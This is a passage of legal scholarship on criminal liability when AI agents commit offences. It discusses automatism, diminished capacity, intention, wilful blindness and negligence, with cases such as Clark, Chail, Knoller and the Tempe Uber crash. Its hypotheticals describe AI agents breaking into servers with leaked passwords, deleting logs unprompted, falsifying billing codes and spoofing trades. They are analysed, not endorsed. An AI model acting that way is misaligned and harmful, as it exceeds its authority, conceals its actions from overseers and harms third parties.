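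Section 33.1 covers only violent offences, so it could not apply to the shop owner. It has some appeal as a model for judging users of AI agents, because it makes blame depend on what a person did before losing control. The Department of Justice Canada lists relevant factors, including the known effects of the substance, the quantity, the setting and whether a sober person was supervising. A court could ask similar questions about an AI agent: what it was known to do, how many passwords it had, what systems it could reach and whether anybody was checking its work. Switching off confirmation requests would count heavily against the user, because it removes supervision. Ignoring an alert would usually be worse than granting wide permissions at the start, because by then the user had a specific reason to worry.

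Relying on somebody else's supervision can reduce a person's blame for giving up control. A speaker at the parliamentary hearings, whose remarks appear on openparliament.ca, gave the example of a person who takes crystal meth at a supervised drug consumption site. The person can foresee losing control but reasonably expects the staff to keep them away from others, so it may be unfair to blame them for harm they cause after somebody leaves a door unlocked. A user whose employer had promised to monitor the AI agent overnight could make the same argument.

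### A separate offence of causing the condition

Section 323a of the German Criminal Code avoids the problem of missing mens rea by punishing the intoxication. It applies to a person who intentionally or negligently becomes intoxicated and then commits a wrongful act, if the court cannot punish that act because intoxication removed, or may have removed, the person's criminal responsibility. The maximum sentence is five years, or the maximum for the wrongful act if that is lower. On the prevailing view, the wrongful act is only a condition of punishment, so the prosecutor need not prove that the accused foresaw it. Critics object that whether becoming intoxicated is a crime then depends on something for which the accused may not be at fault.

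Canada could have taken this course. Justice Kasirer suggested an offence of "dangerous intoxication", Global News reports. The government preferred the negligence test because, as one of its lawyers told the House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights, a conviction for dangerous intoxication might not carry the same stigma or sentence as one for sexual assault. The head of Manitoba's prosecution service worried instead that such an offence could criminalise addiction or poverty.

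The shop owner was sober, so no intoxication offence applies. A legislature could create a similar offence for AI agents, such as running an agent with access to other people's credentials and no working safeguards, if the agent then causes a specified kind of harm. The court would then judge how the user set permissions and confirmations and whether they ignored alerts, and would not have to treat a careless user as having intended to hack anyone. The offence would have to define the required safeguards clearly, or Desmond's complaint about drivers who cannot know when they are breaking the law would fully apply to it.

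### Version B: the dismissed alert

In version B, the AI agent broke into the competitor's server last week. The owner dismissed the alert, then gave the agent the same kind of task again. The owner was awake on both occasions, so there is no automatism plea that prior fault could defeat. The prosecutor needs evidence of what the owner intended and knew on the second evening, and the alert may provide it.

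Suppose the alert stated plainly that the AI agent had signed in to the competitor's server with a leaked password. The owner read it, used the price list the agent had brought back, and a week later asked for the new one. A jury could infer that the owner wanted the same thing done again. That would justify a conviction in England based on the owner's state of mind while typing the second request, without relying on any fault from the week before. At the other extreme, suppose the alert said only "unusual activity" and the owner swiped it away with a dozen others. The owner was perhaps negligent, but did not know that any break-in had happened.

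On the most natural reading of version B, which lies between these, the owner understood roughly what had happened, thought it might happen again, and carried on because the prices were worth having. That is recklessness, which is not enough for the English offence. Suspecting that the AI agent might misbehave also falls short of the awareness that American federal prosecutors must be ready to prove. On this reading, the owner should be acquitted of unauthorised access in both countries.

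*Bailey* does not support an argument that the owner's fault in ignoring last week's alert makes up for the missing intention. Assault can be committed recklessly, so the Court of Appeal could consider whether the defendant had been reckless earlier and still be looking for the kind of fault that assault requires. Using recklessness to prove an intent to secure access would change the kind of fault as well as the time. English law does not allow that even against people who were drunk, and the owner was sober. The owner must also have the guilty knowledge while typing the new task, so last week's fault came too early.

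The prosecutor could reply that a person who ignores a warning in order to profit is hardly better than one who intends the break-in. Many people would agree, but that is an argument for creating a different offence or lowering the mental element of this one, which a legislature would have to do.

A different harm would change the result. If the AI agent had been steering a delivery robot that fatally hit someone, and the owner had ignored an earlier alert that it had nearly run somebody over, the reasoning in *Decina* would apply almost unchanged. In England, gross negligence can be enough for manslaughter.

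### What the earlier chooser must foresee

Philosophers call the idea behind these doctrines "tracing": a person can be to blame for something they did without control or awareness because the blame traces back to an earlier choice they made freely. In *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005), Manuel Vargas argues that people often could not have foreseen the later harm when they made the earlier choice. His best-known example is Jeff, who notices as a teenager that the boys who behave like jerks are popular with girls, and turns himself into one. Years later, as a manager, he lays off employees very callously, and by then his manner is so ingrained that he sees nothing wrong with it. Most people would blame him, yet a fifteen-year-old could hardly have foreseen those layoffs. Vargas argues that if tracing requires foresight at the time of the original choice, it cannot explain why we blame people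 like Jeff.

In *The Truth about Tracing* (2009), John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Vargas describes the outcome too specifically. The teenager could foresee that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat people badly, even though he could not foresee that he would mistreat those employees on that day. Fischer and Tognazzini think that if a person could not have foreseen the outcome even in general terms, we should either stop blaming that person or find the fault in something the person did later.

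This is convincing about Jeff, because he set out to learn to treat people badly. But it leaves open how generally the foreseen outcome can be described. Almost anybody making almost any choice can foresee that "something bad might happen", so blame on that basis would be unlimited. Canada's dispute over section 33.1 is partly about the same question. The House of Commons Standing Committee on Justice and Human Rights recommended that Parliament, when it reviewed the law, consider requiring only that loss of control be foreseeable. The section now also directs courts to consider the risk of harm to another person.

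The definition of the offence is a sensible guide to how specifically the user of an AI agent must foresee what it does. The user should be able to foresee that this AI agent, given this sort of task and these permissions, might enter somebody else's computer without consent. The user need not foresee which server it will enter, which password it will use or at what hour, but foreseeing only that AI agents sometimes do strange things is too vague. The owner in version A had no particular reason to think the agent might enter somebody else's computer without consent, while the owner in version B had seen it happen.

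News reports can also make a danger foreseeable. After two high-profile cases involving magic mushrooms, the Department of Justice Canada suggested that reasonable people ought now to know that large quantities can lead to a violent loss of control. The July 2026 intrusion into Hugging Face could make the danger from AI agents foreseeable in the same way, although it is stronger evidence about agents on security tests than about one sent to look up prices.

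Users will give answers like those that worried Grant, saying either that the AI agent had worked for months without trouble or that they had never used one before. A clean record deserves some weight, but less than the Toronto father's years of uneventful cannabis use, because a developer can replace the model behind an AI agent overnight. For the same reason, a user who had ignored a bad record could say they thought a new model had fixed the problem.

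## Diminished capacity and the mentally disordered user

In version E, the shop owner was awake and typed the task deliberately, which rules out automatism. The owner had also done nothing blameworthy to bring on the psychosis, so there is no prior fault to consider. The owner's answer to the charge is that they believed the server belonged to the shop. How a court treats that belief depends partly on what the court means by "diminished capacity", a name lawyers use for two different doctrines.

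### Two doctrines with one name

The American legal scholar Stephen Morse distinguished two doctrines in a 1984 article, *Undiminished Confusion in Diminished Capacity*, and explains them again in his encyclopedia entry *Diminished Capacity*. The first is the denial of mens rea on the ground of mental disorder. The second is a partial excuse, in which the prosecutor has proved mens rea but the accused asks for a less serious conviction because the disorder impaired their ability to reason. The terms are clearest if "diminished capacity" refers only to the denial of mens rea, and the English term "diminished responsibility" refers to the partial excuse in murder cases.

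Morse thinks the denial of mens rea hardly needs a separate name. A diner who takes someone else's umbrella, believing it is his own, lacks the intent to steal whether his mistake came from a delusion or simple absent-mindedness.

Such cases are rare, however, because mental disorder usually affects people's reasons for acting and leaves their intentions intact. Morse and Hoffman (2007), in *The Uneasy Entente Between Insanity and Mens Rea*, cite Daniel M'Naghten, whose case produced the insanity rules. He believed that the Tories were plotting to kill him, and shot the Prime Minister's secretary, whom he mistook for the Prime Minister. Andrea Yates drowned her five children because she believed that Satan would otherwise torment them for eternity. Both intended to kill a human being, despite their grave delusions.

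A delusion can negate mens rea when it concerns a fact the offence requires the accused to know or intend. In *People v. Wetmore* (1978), a Californian charged with burglary said he had believed that the flat he entered and the property in it were his own. If he did believe this, he did not intend to steal. Disorder can also make an innocent explanation more believable. Morse and Hoffman imagine a psychotic man who gets lost on a winter night and breaks into a building. He can intend to steal, but his confusion helps to explain why he might have wanted only to keep warm.

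That example also shows why they object to asking whether the accused had the *capacity* to form mens rea. Most people, including most people with severe mental illness, can form an intention to kill, but the court must decide whether this person did so on this occasion. Evidence of disorder never defeats a charge of negligence, because the law compares the accused with a reasonable person, who does not have delusions.

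The case for a partial excuse rests on the fact that people can be more or less able to reason. The insanity defence is all or nothing, so a person whose illness falls just short of it can receive the same conviction as somebody who is well. Morse considers the case for a general partial excuse strong, and points out that judges already accept its logic when they give mentally ill offenders lighter sentences. Neither England nor any American state has such an excuse. Courts say that creating excuses is a job for legislatures, which seldom pass laws that help offenders. Courts and legislatures both worry about weak claims and the early release of dangerous people.

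### California's merger of the doctrines

California's Supreme Court merged the two doctrines in a series of murder cases. *California's Diminished Capacity Defense* (Weinstock, Leong and Silva, 1996) traces the development. In 1959 the court made the modest point that if the law grades homicides by mental state, an accused should be able to show that he lacked the one alleged. Then it began to redefine the mental states. After *People v. Wolff* (1964), premeditation depended partly on how far the accused could "maturely and meaningfully reflect" on the gravity of the killing.

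*People v. Conley* (1966) did the same to malice, the element that separates murder from manslaughter. The court held that malice required an awareness of the duty to act within the law. A defendant who killed intentionally and without provocation could therefore avoid a murder conviction if mental illness had removed that awareness. Morse objects that this was a partial excuse presented as an element of the crime.

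Weinstock and colleagues, who are psychiatrists, still regard the old law as a valuable model. Jurors could hear why a person had killed and choose a verdict to fit, instead of being limited to full guilt or insanity. That is a good argument for a partial excuse, but a weaker one for hiding it inside the definition of malice, which meant the prosecutor had to prove beyond reasonable doubt that a killer understood a social duty.

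The merger ended after the trial of Dan White, who had killed San Francisco's mayor and a city supervisor. The jury convicted him only of manslaughter. One expert had mentioned that White ate junk food, and the press ridiculed the "Twinkies defense". California's legislature abolished diminished capacity in 1981, and voters approved a similar measure the next year. Defendants can still use evidence of mental disorder to show that they did not actually form a required specific intent, an argument Californian lawyers call "diminished actuality". Expert witnesses may describe the disorder but may not tell the jury whether the defendant had the intent. A defendant with Wetmore's delusion should therefore still have a defence.

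### Clark v. Arizona

Arizona took a harder line, and the United States Supreme Court allowed it. The facts come from the court's 2006 opinion, reproduced on FindLaw. In June 2000 Eric Clark, aged 17, was driving a pickup truck around a residential block in Flagstaff with music blaring. Jeffrey Moritz, a uniformed police officer in a marked car, pulled him over, and less than a minute later Clark shot Moritz dead.

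Nobody disputed that Clark had paranoid schizophrenia. Witnesses said he believed that aliens, some of them impersonating government agents, were trying to kill him and that only bullets could stop them. But a few weeks earlier he had told people that he wanted to shoot police officers. The charge was intentionally or knowingly killing an officer in the line of duty, so it mattered whether he had thought Moritz was a policeman or an alien.

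The trial judge held that Arizona law prevented him from considering the psychiatric evidence on that question. He could consider it only in relation to insanity, which Clark had to prove by "clear and convincing evidence". Clark failed, and the judge convicted him of first-degree murder and sentenced him to life imprisonment.

The Supreme Court upheld Arizona's rule, by five votes to four on this point. It divided the evidence into three categories. Arizona had to let Clark use the first, "observation evidence" about what he did and said, to contest mens rea. The other two were expert evidence that he had a mental disease and expert opinion about his capacity to reason or to form mens rea, and the state could confine both to the insanity defence. The majority gave two main reasons. Arizona was entitled to make defendants prove insanity, and that burden would mean little if the same evidence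 could win an acquittal by raising a reasonable doubt about mens rea. Diagnoses could also mislead jurors, since two experts had agreed that Clark was schizophrenic but disagreed about what followed from the diagnosis.

Morse and Hoffman reply that the majority confused mens rea with insanity. If Clark believed he was shooting an alien, he did not knowingly kill a police officer, so he did not need an excuse. They also think the categories are unworkable. A witness could describe the wind chimes Clark had rigged up to warn him of intruders, but the behaviour is hard to interpret without an explanation of paranoid schizophrenia. Courts also rely on psychiatric diagnoses for many other decisions, including whether somebody is fit to stand trial.

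Their criticism is persuasive on the main point. The prosecutor has to prove mens rea, and excluding relevant evidence on that issue makes it easier to convict someone who lacked mens rea. A judge could address the legitimate worry about misleading jurors by excluding unreliable testimony case by case. The decision permits but does not require states to restrict the evidence. According to Morse's encyclopedia entry, about half of American jurisdictions excluded it entirely.

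### Diminished responsibility in England

England has a partial excuse in statutory form, but only for murder. Section 52 of the *Coroners and Justice Act 2009* rewrote it with effect from October 2010. Under the heading *Partial defence to murder*, the statute sets four conditions:

- The accused had an abnormality of mental functioning.
- The abnormality arose from a recognised medical condition.
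- It substantially impaired the accused's ability to understand the nature of their conduct, to form a rational judgement or to exercise self-control. One of these is enough.
- It explains the accused's part in the killing, which means that it caused their conduct or was a significant contributory factor.

A successful plea of diminished responsibility reduces murder to manslaughter but has no effect on other charges, even when they arise from the same episode. In *R v Herbert* (Judiciary of England and Wales, 2023), a patient at a psychiatric hospital in Basingstoke killed one fellow patient and attacked another. He pleaded guilty to manslaughter by reason of diminished responsibility for the killing and to an ordinary assault offence for the attack on the survivor.

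Diminished responsibility will seldom help the user of an AI agent, because it is a defence only to murder. Someone must have died, and the user must have had the intention that murder requires, for example by deliberately sending a delivery robot to run a person down. A user whose AI agent breaks into computers, commits fraud or sells banned goods cannot plead diminished responsibility, however ill they were.

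### Version E: the deluded owner

The shop owner in version E has to rely on denying mens rea. Suppose the psychosis made the owner believe that the competitor's business was a secret branch of the shop, and the owner told the AI agent to get next season's prices "from our other server". The owner intended the AI agent to enter that server. But the English offence also requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, and the owner thought they had the right to authorise it. Wetmore made the same kind of defence about entering a flat.

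The belief does not have to be reasonable. Courts once excluded evidence of mistakes caused by mental disorder, because only a reasonable mistake counted and such a mistake is never reasonable. That approach cannot work for an offence that requires knowledge.

If the jury thinks the owner may have had this delusion, it cannot convict the owner of unauthorised access. An English judge might still treat the plea as insanity, because the delusion has an internal cause, and the owner would then face the special verdict and possibly a hospital order.

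In the United States the charge would be federal, so Arizona's rule would not decide the case. If the federal court admitted the psychiatric evidence on mens rea, the owner would only need to raise a reasonable doubt. If it did not, the owner would have to prove insanity, with clear and convincing evidence that a severe mental disease prevented them from appreciating what they were doing or that it was wrong. The same delusion could therefore lead to an acquittal or a conviction, depending on whether the court considered it on mens rea or only on insanity.

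This assumes that the owner expected the AI agent to enter the server. An owner who only asked about prices and had no warning sign would lack guilty knowledge, for the same reason as the healthy owner in version A.

A small change to the delusion reverses the result. Suppose the owner knew that the server was the competitor's, but believed that the competitor was poisoning customers and that the price list contained the proof. This owner knows that nobody has consented to the access, and so has the mens rea, just as M'Naghten and Yates did. Diminished responsibility is unavailable because nobody has died. Unless the illness meets the test for insanity, it can affect only the sentence, even if this owner is more seriously ill than the one who was mistaken about whose server it was.

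### The chatbot and the plan to kill the Queen

In *R v Chail* (2023), the best-known English case involving both a psychotic defendant and an AI system, the defendant's mental disorder affected only his sentence. According to Mr Justice Hilliard's sentencing remarks, a police officer found Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, in the private grounds of Windsor Castle on Christmas morning in 2021. He was wearing a metal mask and carrying a loaded crossbow, and he said he was there to kill the Queen.

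Earlier that month Chail had joined Replika, an app that lets users create artificial companions, and created one called Sarai. Krook quotes Sarai as replying "I'm impressed" when Chail said he was an assassin, and "That's very wise" when he named his target. But Sarai had also told him that his purpose was to live, and Chail later told the police that remembering this made him give up the plan.

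The sentencing remarks record the opinions of two psychiatrists. One thought Chail had been particularly vulnerable to encouragement, and the other thought the chatbot might have reinforced his intentions. The remarks do not contain the finding, which Krook attributes to the judge, that the chatbot's encouragement was part of the reason for the crime. Chail had formed his plan early in 2021 and bought the crossbow in November, before he joined Replika.

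Chail pleaded guilty to three offences. According to the Crown Prosecution Service's *Windsor Castle intruder pleads guilty to threatening to kill Her late Majesty*, one of them required an intent to use the crossbow to injure the Queen. The court therefore never had to decide whether his illness negated mens rea. It probably did not, because Chail knew he had come to kill the Queen, even though he believed that he was becoming a Sith Lord, a villain from *Star Wars*, and that he would be united with Sarai after death.

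At the sentencing hearing, the psychiatrists disagreed about whether Chail had been psychotic. The judge, Mr Justice Hilliard, accepted that he was psychotic by the day of the offence and reduced the term for each offence by about a sixth because of mental disorder, before making further reductions for the guilty pleas and the overall total. He sentenced Chail to nine years in custody, starting in a secure hospital, and a further five years on licence. Hilliard thought Chail's responsibility was still "significant" because Chail had conceived the idea before he became ill.

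If Chail had killed the Queen and been charged with murder, he could have argued diminished responsibility. Because he stopped, he could not use this partial defence, although the same illness had affected the same plan. This odd result supports Morse's argument for a partial excuse that applies to crimes generally.

More recent disputes about delusions and chatbots include civil claims. *You Are Not Delusional... You Are Prophetic* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports a lawsuit alleging that OpenAI's ChatGPT stoked the religious delusions of an Alabama woman who killed herself in 2025 by walking onto an interstate highway. That claim concerns the chatbot's effect on its user, so the court does not have to decide whether she had the mens rea for a crime. Such conversations could still matter in a criminal trial. If the shop owner had spent weeks telling a chatbot about the secret branch, the record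 would help to show that the delusion was real and predated the arrest.

### Disordered wishes and orderly plans

Courts usually treat careful planning as evidence that the accused intended the result and that their mind was working reasonably well. In *Clark*, the state's psychiatrist relied on evidence that Clark had circled the block as if to lure the police, then run away and hidden the gun. In *Chail*, Hilliard noted that the defendant had bought equipment, practised with the crossbow and concealed his purpose, and had never become incoherent or disorganised.

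Planning is strong evidence of intention. A person who buys a crossbow, a rope ladder and a train ticket to Windsor probably went to the castle on purpose. Planning is weaker evidence of a sound mind because, as Morse and Hoffman stress, people with severe delusions can carry out their intentions perfectly competently. It is still some evidence of a sound mind when the accused did the planning, since it shows that they could remember a goal, put steps in order and keep a secret.

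An AI agent weakens both inferences because it can supply the organisation that the user lacks. The shop owner might type three rambling paragraphs about spies, the weather and next season's prices. A capable AI agent would pick out the request it could act on, find the server, try the leaked password and file the price list neatly in a folder. An investigator who saw only the break-in would picture a calm and methodical intruder, but the method was the AI agent's and is very little evidence of whether the owner could form a rational judgement that evening.

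Concealment is just as unreliable. Hiding a gun suggests that the person who hid it knew they had done wrong, but if an AI agent deletes the server's log files without being told to, the deletion is no evidence that its user knew they had done wrong.

The prosecutor needs evidence of what the owner personally contributed. A message that named the server, an answer to the AI agent's question about which password to use, or a correction to its plan would each show the owner reasoning about the task. Using the price list sensibly the next morning would also show this, but it is evidence about a later time. The wording of the request calls for some caution, because people can ask a chatbot to tidy up a message before sending it.

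Defence lawyers sometimes point to bizarre conduct as a sign of mental disorder, but an AI agent can behave bizarrely on behalf of a mentally healthy user. A court should not infer that a user has a mental disorder from strange steps the user did not choose.

Chail's chatbot only talked, so he made the preparations himself and the judge could learn something about his mind from them. The judge could have learned much less from the preparations if an AI agent had researched the Queen's movements, ordered the crossbow and booked the train. The judge would still have had Chail's journal, his video and his applications to join the army and the Ministry of Defence Police, some of which he made before he became psychotic, to get closer to the royal family.

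### Defective AI agents and overloaded supervisors

The doctrine of diminished capacity does not cover an AI agent that malfunctions, although a model that confuses two companies' servers may seem to resemble the owner in version E. The doctrine concerns evidence that an accused person lacked mens rea, and the AI agent is not an accused person. The English partial defence does not apply either, because it requires a person with a recognised medical condition. Whether or not the law should ever allow machines defences of their own, a model's defects can be evidence about the people around it. Its confusion of servers is evidence of the developer's fault if the developer knew about the problem and sold the model anyway. The same defect supports a user's denial of knowledge if the user was unaware of it.

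An employee supervising forty AI agents at once might approve six hundred requests in a shift, including one to enter another company's server, and be too exhausted to take in what that request said. California's old defence might have come closest to covering this, because it extended to "states of psychological tension" well short of severe illness. Under current law, exhaustion is not in itself a mental disorder. An employee made clinically ill by the work could use the English partial defence, but only against a charge of murder.

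Like the user who clicks "approve" while watching football, the supervisor can answer a charge of unauthorised access by denying knowledge, without relying on either doctrine. On a charge of negligence, the workload may be relevant to what a reasonable person could have noticed, but a prosecutor could reply that a reasonable person would have stopped approving requests they had no time to read. The workload is also evidence against the employer, who decided that one person should watch forty AI agents.

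## Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence behind an AI agent

The exhausted supervisor and the sleeping shop owner would both deny knowledge, which defeats a charge that requires it. That denial is a weaker answer to a charge of recklessness, and it may be no answer to a charge of negligence, because the alleged fault can be the failure to notice the danger.

### Intention and unwanted side effects

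An owner who types "log in to their server with this password and copy the price list" intends the access, even though software carries it out. *Human–Robot Interactions and Substantive Law* (Gless and Whalen-Bridge, 2024) treats a robot that somebody deliberately uses for a crime as a tool, whether it is purely mechanical, like a gun, or has some features of intelligence.

A person can also intend a result they would rather avoid. Suppose the owner tells the AI agent to reload every page of the competitor's website thousands of times a minute to catch each price change, and knows that the traffic will knock the site offline. The owner would prefer the site to stay up. English lawyers call this oblique intention, and the House of Lords confirmed the test of virtual certainty for it in *R v Woollin* (1998), a murder case.

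AI agents rarely make a particular crime virtually certain. An agent given the same task a hundred times might read the competitor's public catalogue 99 times and use a stolen password once. An owner who knew this would know of a 1% risk on any given night, far short of the virtual certainty required.

But at the same rate, a developer whose AI agents carry out a million such tasks a day can be practically certain that about ten thousand break-ins will follow, without knowing where any of them will happen. If that counted as knowledge of each break-in, a car manufacturer would count as knowingly killing people, since it can be equally certain that some of its cars will be in fatal crashes.

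A good reason to resist this conclusion is that recklessness requires an unjustifiable risk, while knowledge does not. A manufacturer accused of recklessness can therefore point to the benefits of cars. If courts added up small risks until they became certainties, anyone operating on a large enough scale would lose the chance to argue that the risk was worth taking. The developer's statistics are better treated as evidence of recklessness, which lets the developer defend the risk, although ten thousand break-ins a day would be very hard to justify.

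### Instructions to succeed "by any means"

Suppose the owner instead writes "I need their prices by Friday, by any means". A prosecutor could argue that the owner had a conditional intention, meaning an intention to do something only if necessary. In *Holloway v. United States* (1999), the defendant took part in armed carjackings. His accomplice said they planned to steal the cars without hurting anyone, but that he would have used his gun if a driver had given him a hard time. The Supreme Court held that this conditional intention was enough for an offence requiring an intent to kill or seriously harm.

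Under the *Model Penal Code*, a conditional intention likewise counts as an intention unless the condition removes the harm the offence is meant to prevent. "Break in if the prices aren't on their website" is therefore an intention to break in, but "Log in if they give us permission" is not, because permission would make the access lawful.

Proving that the owner had any such plan is difficult. People say "whatever it takes" to plumbers and estate agents without contemplating a crime, and nobody can intend, even conditionally, a method they have never thought of. An owner who did not care how the AI agent got the prices was at most reckless.

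The words "by any means" are better evidence against the owner if they come later in the exchange. If the AI agent reports that the prices are not public and asks whether to carry on, and the owner replies "by any means", the owner knows that the obvious lawful method has failed, so a jury could more easily infer that the owner had a break-in in mind. For the same reason, adding "do not break the law" helps an owner who expects the AI agent to find a lawful method, but does little for one who knows there isn't one.

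### Knowledge and deliberate ignorance

Prosecutors can sometimes prove knowledge through wilful blindness, which Just Security describes as deliberately avoiding facts that would make one's conduct unlawful. In *Global-Tech Appliances v. SEB* (2011), a patent case that borrowed the doctrine from criminal law, the United States Supreme Court held that the person must believe there is a high probability that the fact exists and must take deliberate steps to avoid learning of it. English courts also treat people who deliberately shut their eyes to the obvious as having knowledge.

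An owner who never opens the AI agent's activity log because it is eight hundred lines long is careless, not wilfully blind. It would be much closer to wilful blindness if the owner suspected that the agent was using stolen passwords and told it to stop reporting where it got the prices.

Willful blindness is hard to apply to AI agents because of timing. In the standard example, a courier suspects that a suitcase contains drugs but refuses to look inside, and the drugs are already there. When an owner types a request, the AI agent may not yet have chosen a method, so there is no fact about a break-in for the owner to avoid learning. Under the Model Penal Code, awareness of a high probability counts as knowledge of an existing fact, but knowledge of a future result requires practical certainty.

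The prosecutor therefore needs something the owner could have discovered at the time, such as a plan the AI agent displayed and the owner refused to read before clicking "continue". If the owner refuses the next morning to ask where the price list came from, that is too late to count for the previous night's break-in, though it could be evidence about the next request.

Wilful blindness applies only to people who already suspect something. A user who takes care to learn nothing about AI agents may never suspect anything, and so has a better defence than a user who reads the safety documentation. The same is true of recklessness, which also requires awareness of a risk.

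### How specific the foreseen risk must be

The risk that the accused foresaw should match the definition of the offence, both for recklessness and when a court traces blame back to an earlier choice. In a Californian case about two dogs, judges disagreed about how close the match must be.

In January 2001 a very large dog called Bane killed Diane Whipple in the hallway of a San Francisco apartment building. His owner, Marjorie Knoller, had been taking him through the building without a muzzle. According to the Supreme Court of California's *People v. Knoller* (2007), a vet had warned her in writing that her dogs were untrained and would be "a liability in any household". Since then, Bane and a second dog had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs about thirty times. Knoller had admitted in a letter that she was not strong enough to handle Bane.

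The jury convicted her of second-degree murder. In California, that conviction can rest on "implied malice", a conscious disregard for human life, without an intention to kill. Three courts then disagreed about what she had to have foreseen to be guilty.

The trial judge was sure that Knoller and her husband knew the dogs would do "something bad" and that somebody would be badly hurt. But he thought murder required her to know that death was highly probable, and he ordered a new trial on that charge. The Court of Appeal held that awareness of a risk of serious injury was enough. The Supreme Court rejected both tests and held that Knoller had to know she was endangering somebody's life, but did not have to think death was likely. A different judge applied this test in 2008, refused the new trial and sentenced her to 15 years to life, according to the later federal case *Knoller v. Miller*.

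The kind of harm Knoller foresaw had to match the crime, but none of these tests required her to foresee that Bane would kill Whipple, or that he would kill anybody on that day.

For an offence of unauthorised access, the prosecution should have to show that the owner foresaw that the AI agent might break into computers. Foreseeing only that it might misbehave is too general, but the owner need not have foreseen which server it would break into. If the charge is murder, foreseeing a break-in is not enough. An owner who expected the agent to steal a price list, and had no idea that the intrusion could disable a hospital's ventilators, did not consciously disregard human life.

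In *Knoller*, the defendant's husband also produced evidence of friendly encounters with the dogs, and the prosecution's expert replied that good behaviour on some occasions does not rule out violence on others. Similarly, an AI agent that has worked without incident for eleven months could still break into a server. But most users of AI agents are in a better position than Knoller, who had thirty warnings and little reason to take an unmuzzled dog she could not control past her neighbours. A user who has had one ambiguous alert, and whose AI agent does useful work, has a much stronger argument that the risk was small or worth taking.

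### Ford and the companies that know about a defect

A developer is more likely than a user to have documents showing what it knew. In *State v. Ford Motor Co.*, Indiana prosecutors charged Ford with reckless homicide after a fuel-tank fire in one of its Pintos killed three people. According to Just Security, they argued that executives knew about the design flaw and disregarded the danger to save money. The jury acquitted the company.

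Just Security treats the acquittal as a sign of how hard it is to convict a manufacturer. But it is only one verdict, and because juries do not give reasons, we cannot tell whether these jurors doubted that Ford knew enough or thought the risk was acceptable. The prosecution showed that a manufacturer can face such a charge without having intended to hurt anyone.

Suppose a developer's managers read in a test report that their AI agent uses stolen passwords in 2% of difficult research tasks, and that fixing this would delay the launch by six weeks. If they launch anyway, they have foreseen the kind of harm that a charge of recklessness about unauthorised access would require, if there were such an offence. The remaining questions would be whether the launch was justified and how far the company had fallen below accepted safety standards. If the report had stated only that "unexpected behaviour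 remains possible", it would be very weak evidence that the managers foresaw this kind of harm.

### Gross negligence and the Tempe crash

A person can be negligent without having thought about the risk, but criminal courts usually require more than the carelessness that would justify a claim for compensation. In England, a conviction for gross negligence manslaughter also requires a serious and obvious risk of death.

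Simply releasing an unpredictable machine among the public could be considered negligent. Gless and Whalen-Bridge think this view might be reasonable when self-learning robots first appear on the market, but they prefer strict licensing and civil compensation in the long run. They would also consider social benefits when setting the standard of care, since a standard that stopped companies from developing robots could lead to deaths that automated driving might have prevented.

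The defendant in the best-known prosecution, Rafaela Vasquez, was supervising a self-driving car. On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, when it hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking a bicycle across the road. Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, found that Vasquez's account had been streaming a television programme on her phone throughout the journey. She would have had a clear view of Herzberg for the 5.6 seconds before the impact. She had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself.

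The investigators also found serious failings at Uber. In less than a year the company had caught 18 operators breaking the ban on phones, but it rarely checked the cameras inside the cars unless somebody reported a problem. It had no safety division for its self-driving programme. Each car originally carried two operators, but in the autumn of 2017 Uber cut this to one, partly so that it could run more cars.

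The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor oversight among the contributing factors. Its chairman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver in Probe* (2019), called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by the company.

A county prosecutor concluded that there was "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber (Wamsley, *Uber Not Criminally Liable in Death of Woman Hit by Self-Driving Car*). The prosecutor's office did not explain why, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). But prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*). In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment, which carries a far lighter sentence according to Gizmodo, and received three years' supervised probation.

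This outcome is weak evidence that developers are safe from prosecution. The prosecutor may have thought that nobody senior at Uber was negligent enough, that the company's decisions were too remote from the death, or that no individual's fault could be attributed to the company. Each reason would have different consequences for the developer of an AI agent.

### Supervisors as scapegoats

Some legal scholars argue that negligence rules tend to make scapegoats of supervisors like Vasquez. Putting a person beside an unpredictable machine with a duty to step in is an easy solution, but it is fair to blame that person only if they have real control. People are bad at watching a machine that nearly always works, because they come to trust it and their attention drifts. When an alarm sounds, they need time to understand what is happening, and they may have only a few seconds.

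The people who designed the arrangement are harder to blame. A crash or a break-in may result from poor training data, a programmer's oversight, rushed testing and a manager's wish to launch early. Each person involved can say that their contribution was small and that they could not have foreseen the result. The supervisor, by contrast, was present and visibly failed to intervene.

The argument is a sound warning, but it only partly fits Vasquez's case. It was reasonable to expect her to watch the road instead of a television programme, and an attentive driver might have braked in the 5.6 seconds available. But her negligence does not show that Uber was careful, since the company gave her a monotonous job, removed her colleague and hardly ever checked on her.

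A fairer test is whether an attentive person in the same job could have prevented the harm. A supervisor who approves six hundred requests in an eight-hour shift without breaks has an average of 48 seconds for each. If it takes five minutes to find out whether a request involves somebody else's server, even an attentive supervisor could not check every request at that pace.

Gless and Whalen-Bridge observe that if courts presume negligence whenever somebody ignores a robot's warning, people whose machines monitor them may face a stricter standard than people doing the same work without monitoring. A shop owner whose AI agent sends forty alerts a day would then be more likely to be found negligent than one who bought a cheap agent that sends none. Courts could reduce this unfairness by asking whether the ignored alert was clear enough to act on, and whether it was reasonable to use an AI agent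 that gave no warnings.

### The strain on "knowingly" and "willfully"

In *Agentic AI and the Looming Problem of Criminal Scienter*, Peterson and Nolette (2025) argue that AI agents will make many serious American crimes hard to prosecute. ("Scienter" means a guilty state of mind.) The two authors support their argument with two invented cases. Both are lawyers at a firm that defends companies against government enforcement.

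In one scenario, a struggling hospital uses an AI agent to send invoices to the federal government and tells it to maximise receipts without breaking the law. After several months, the agent works out that the hospital needs more money to survive and starts assigning false billing codes that inflate the payments. Health care fraud carries up to ten years in prison, but the accused must have acted "knowingly and willfully".

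In the other, a trading firm instructs its AI agent not to violate securities law, unaware that the training material included a version of the federal statutes from before 2010, when Congress expressly banned "spoofing". Spoofing means placing orders to move the market while intending to cancel them. The agent concludes that it is legal and does it extensively.

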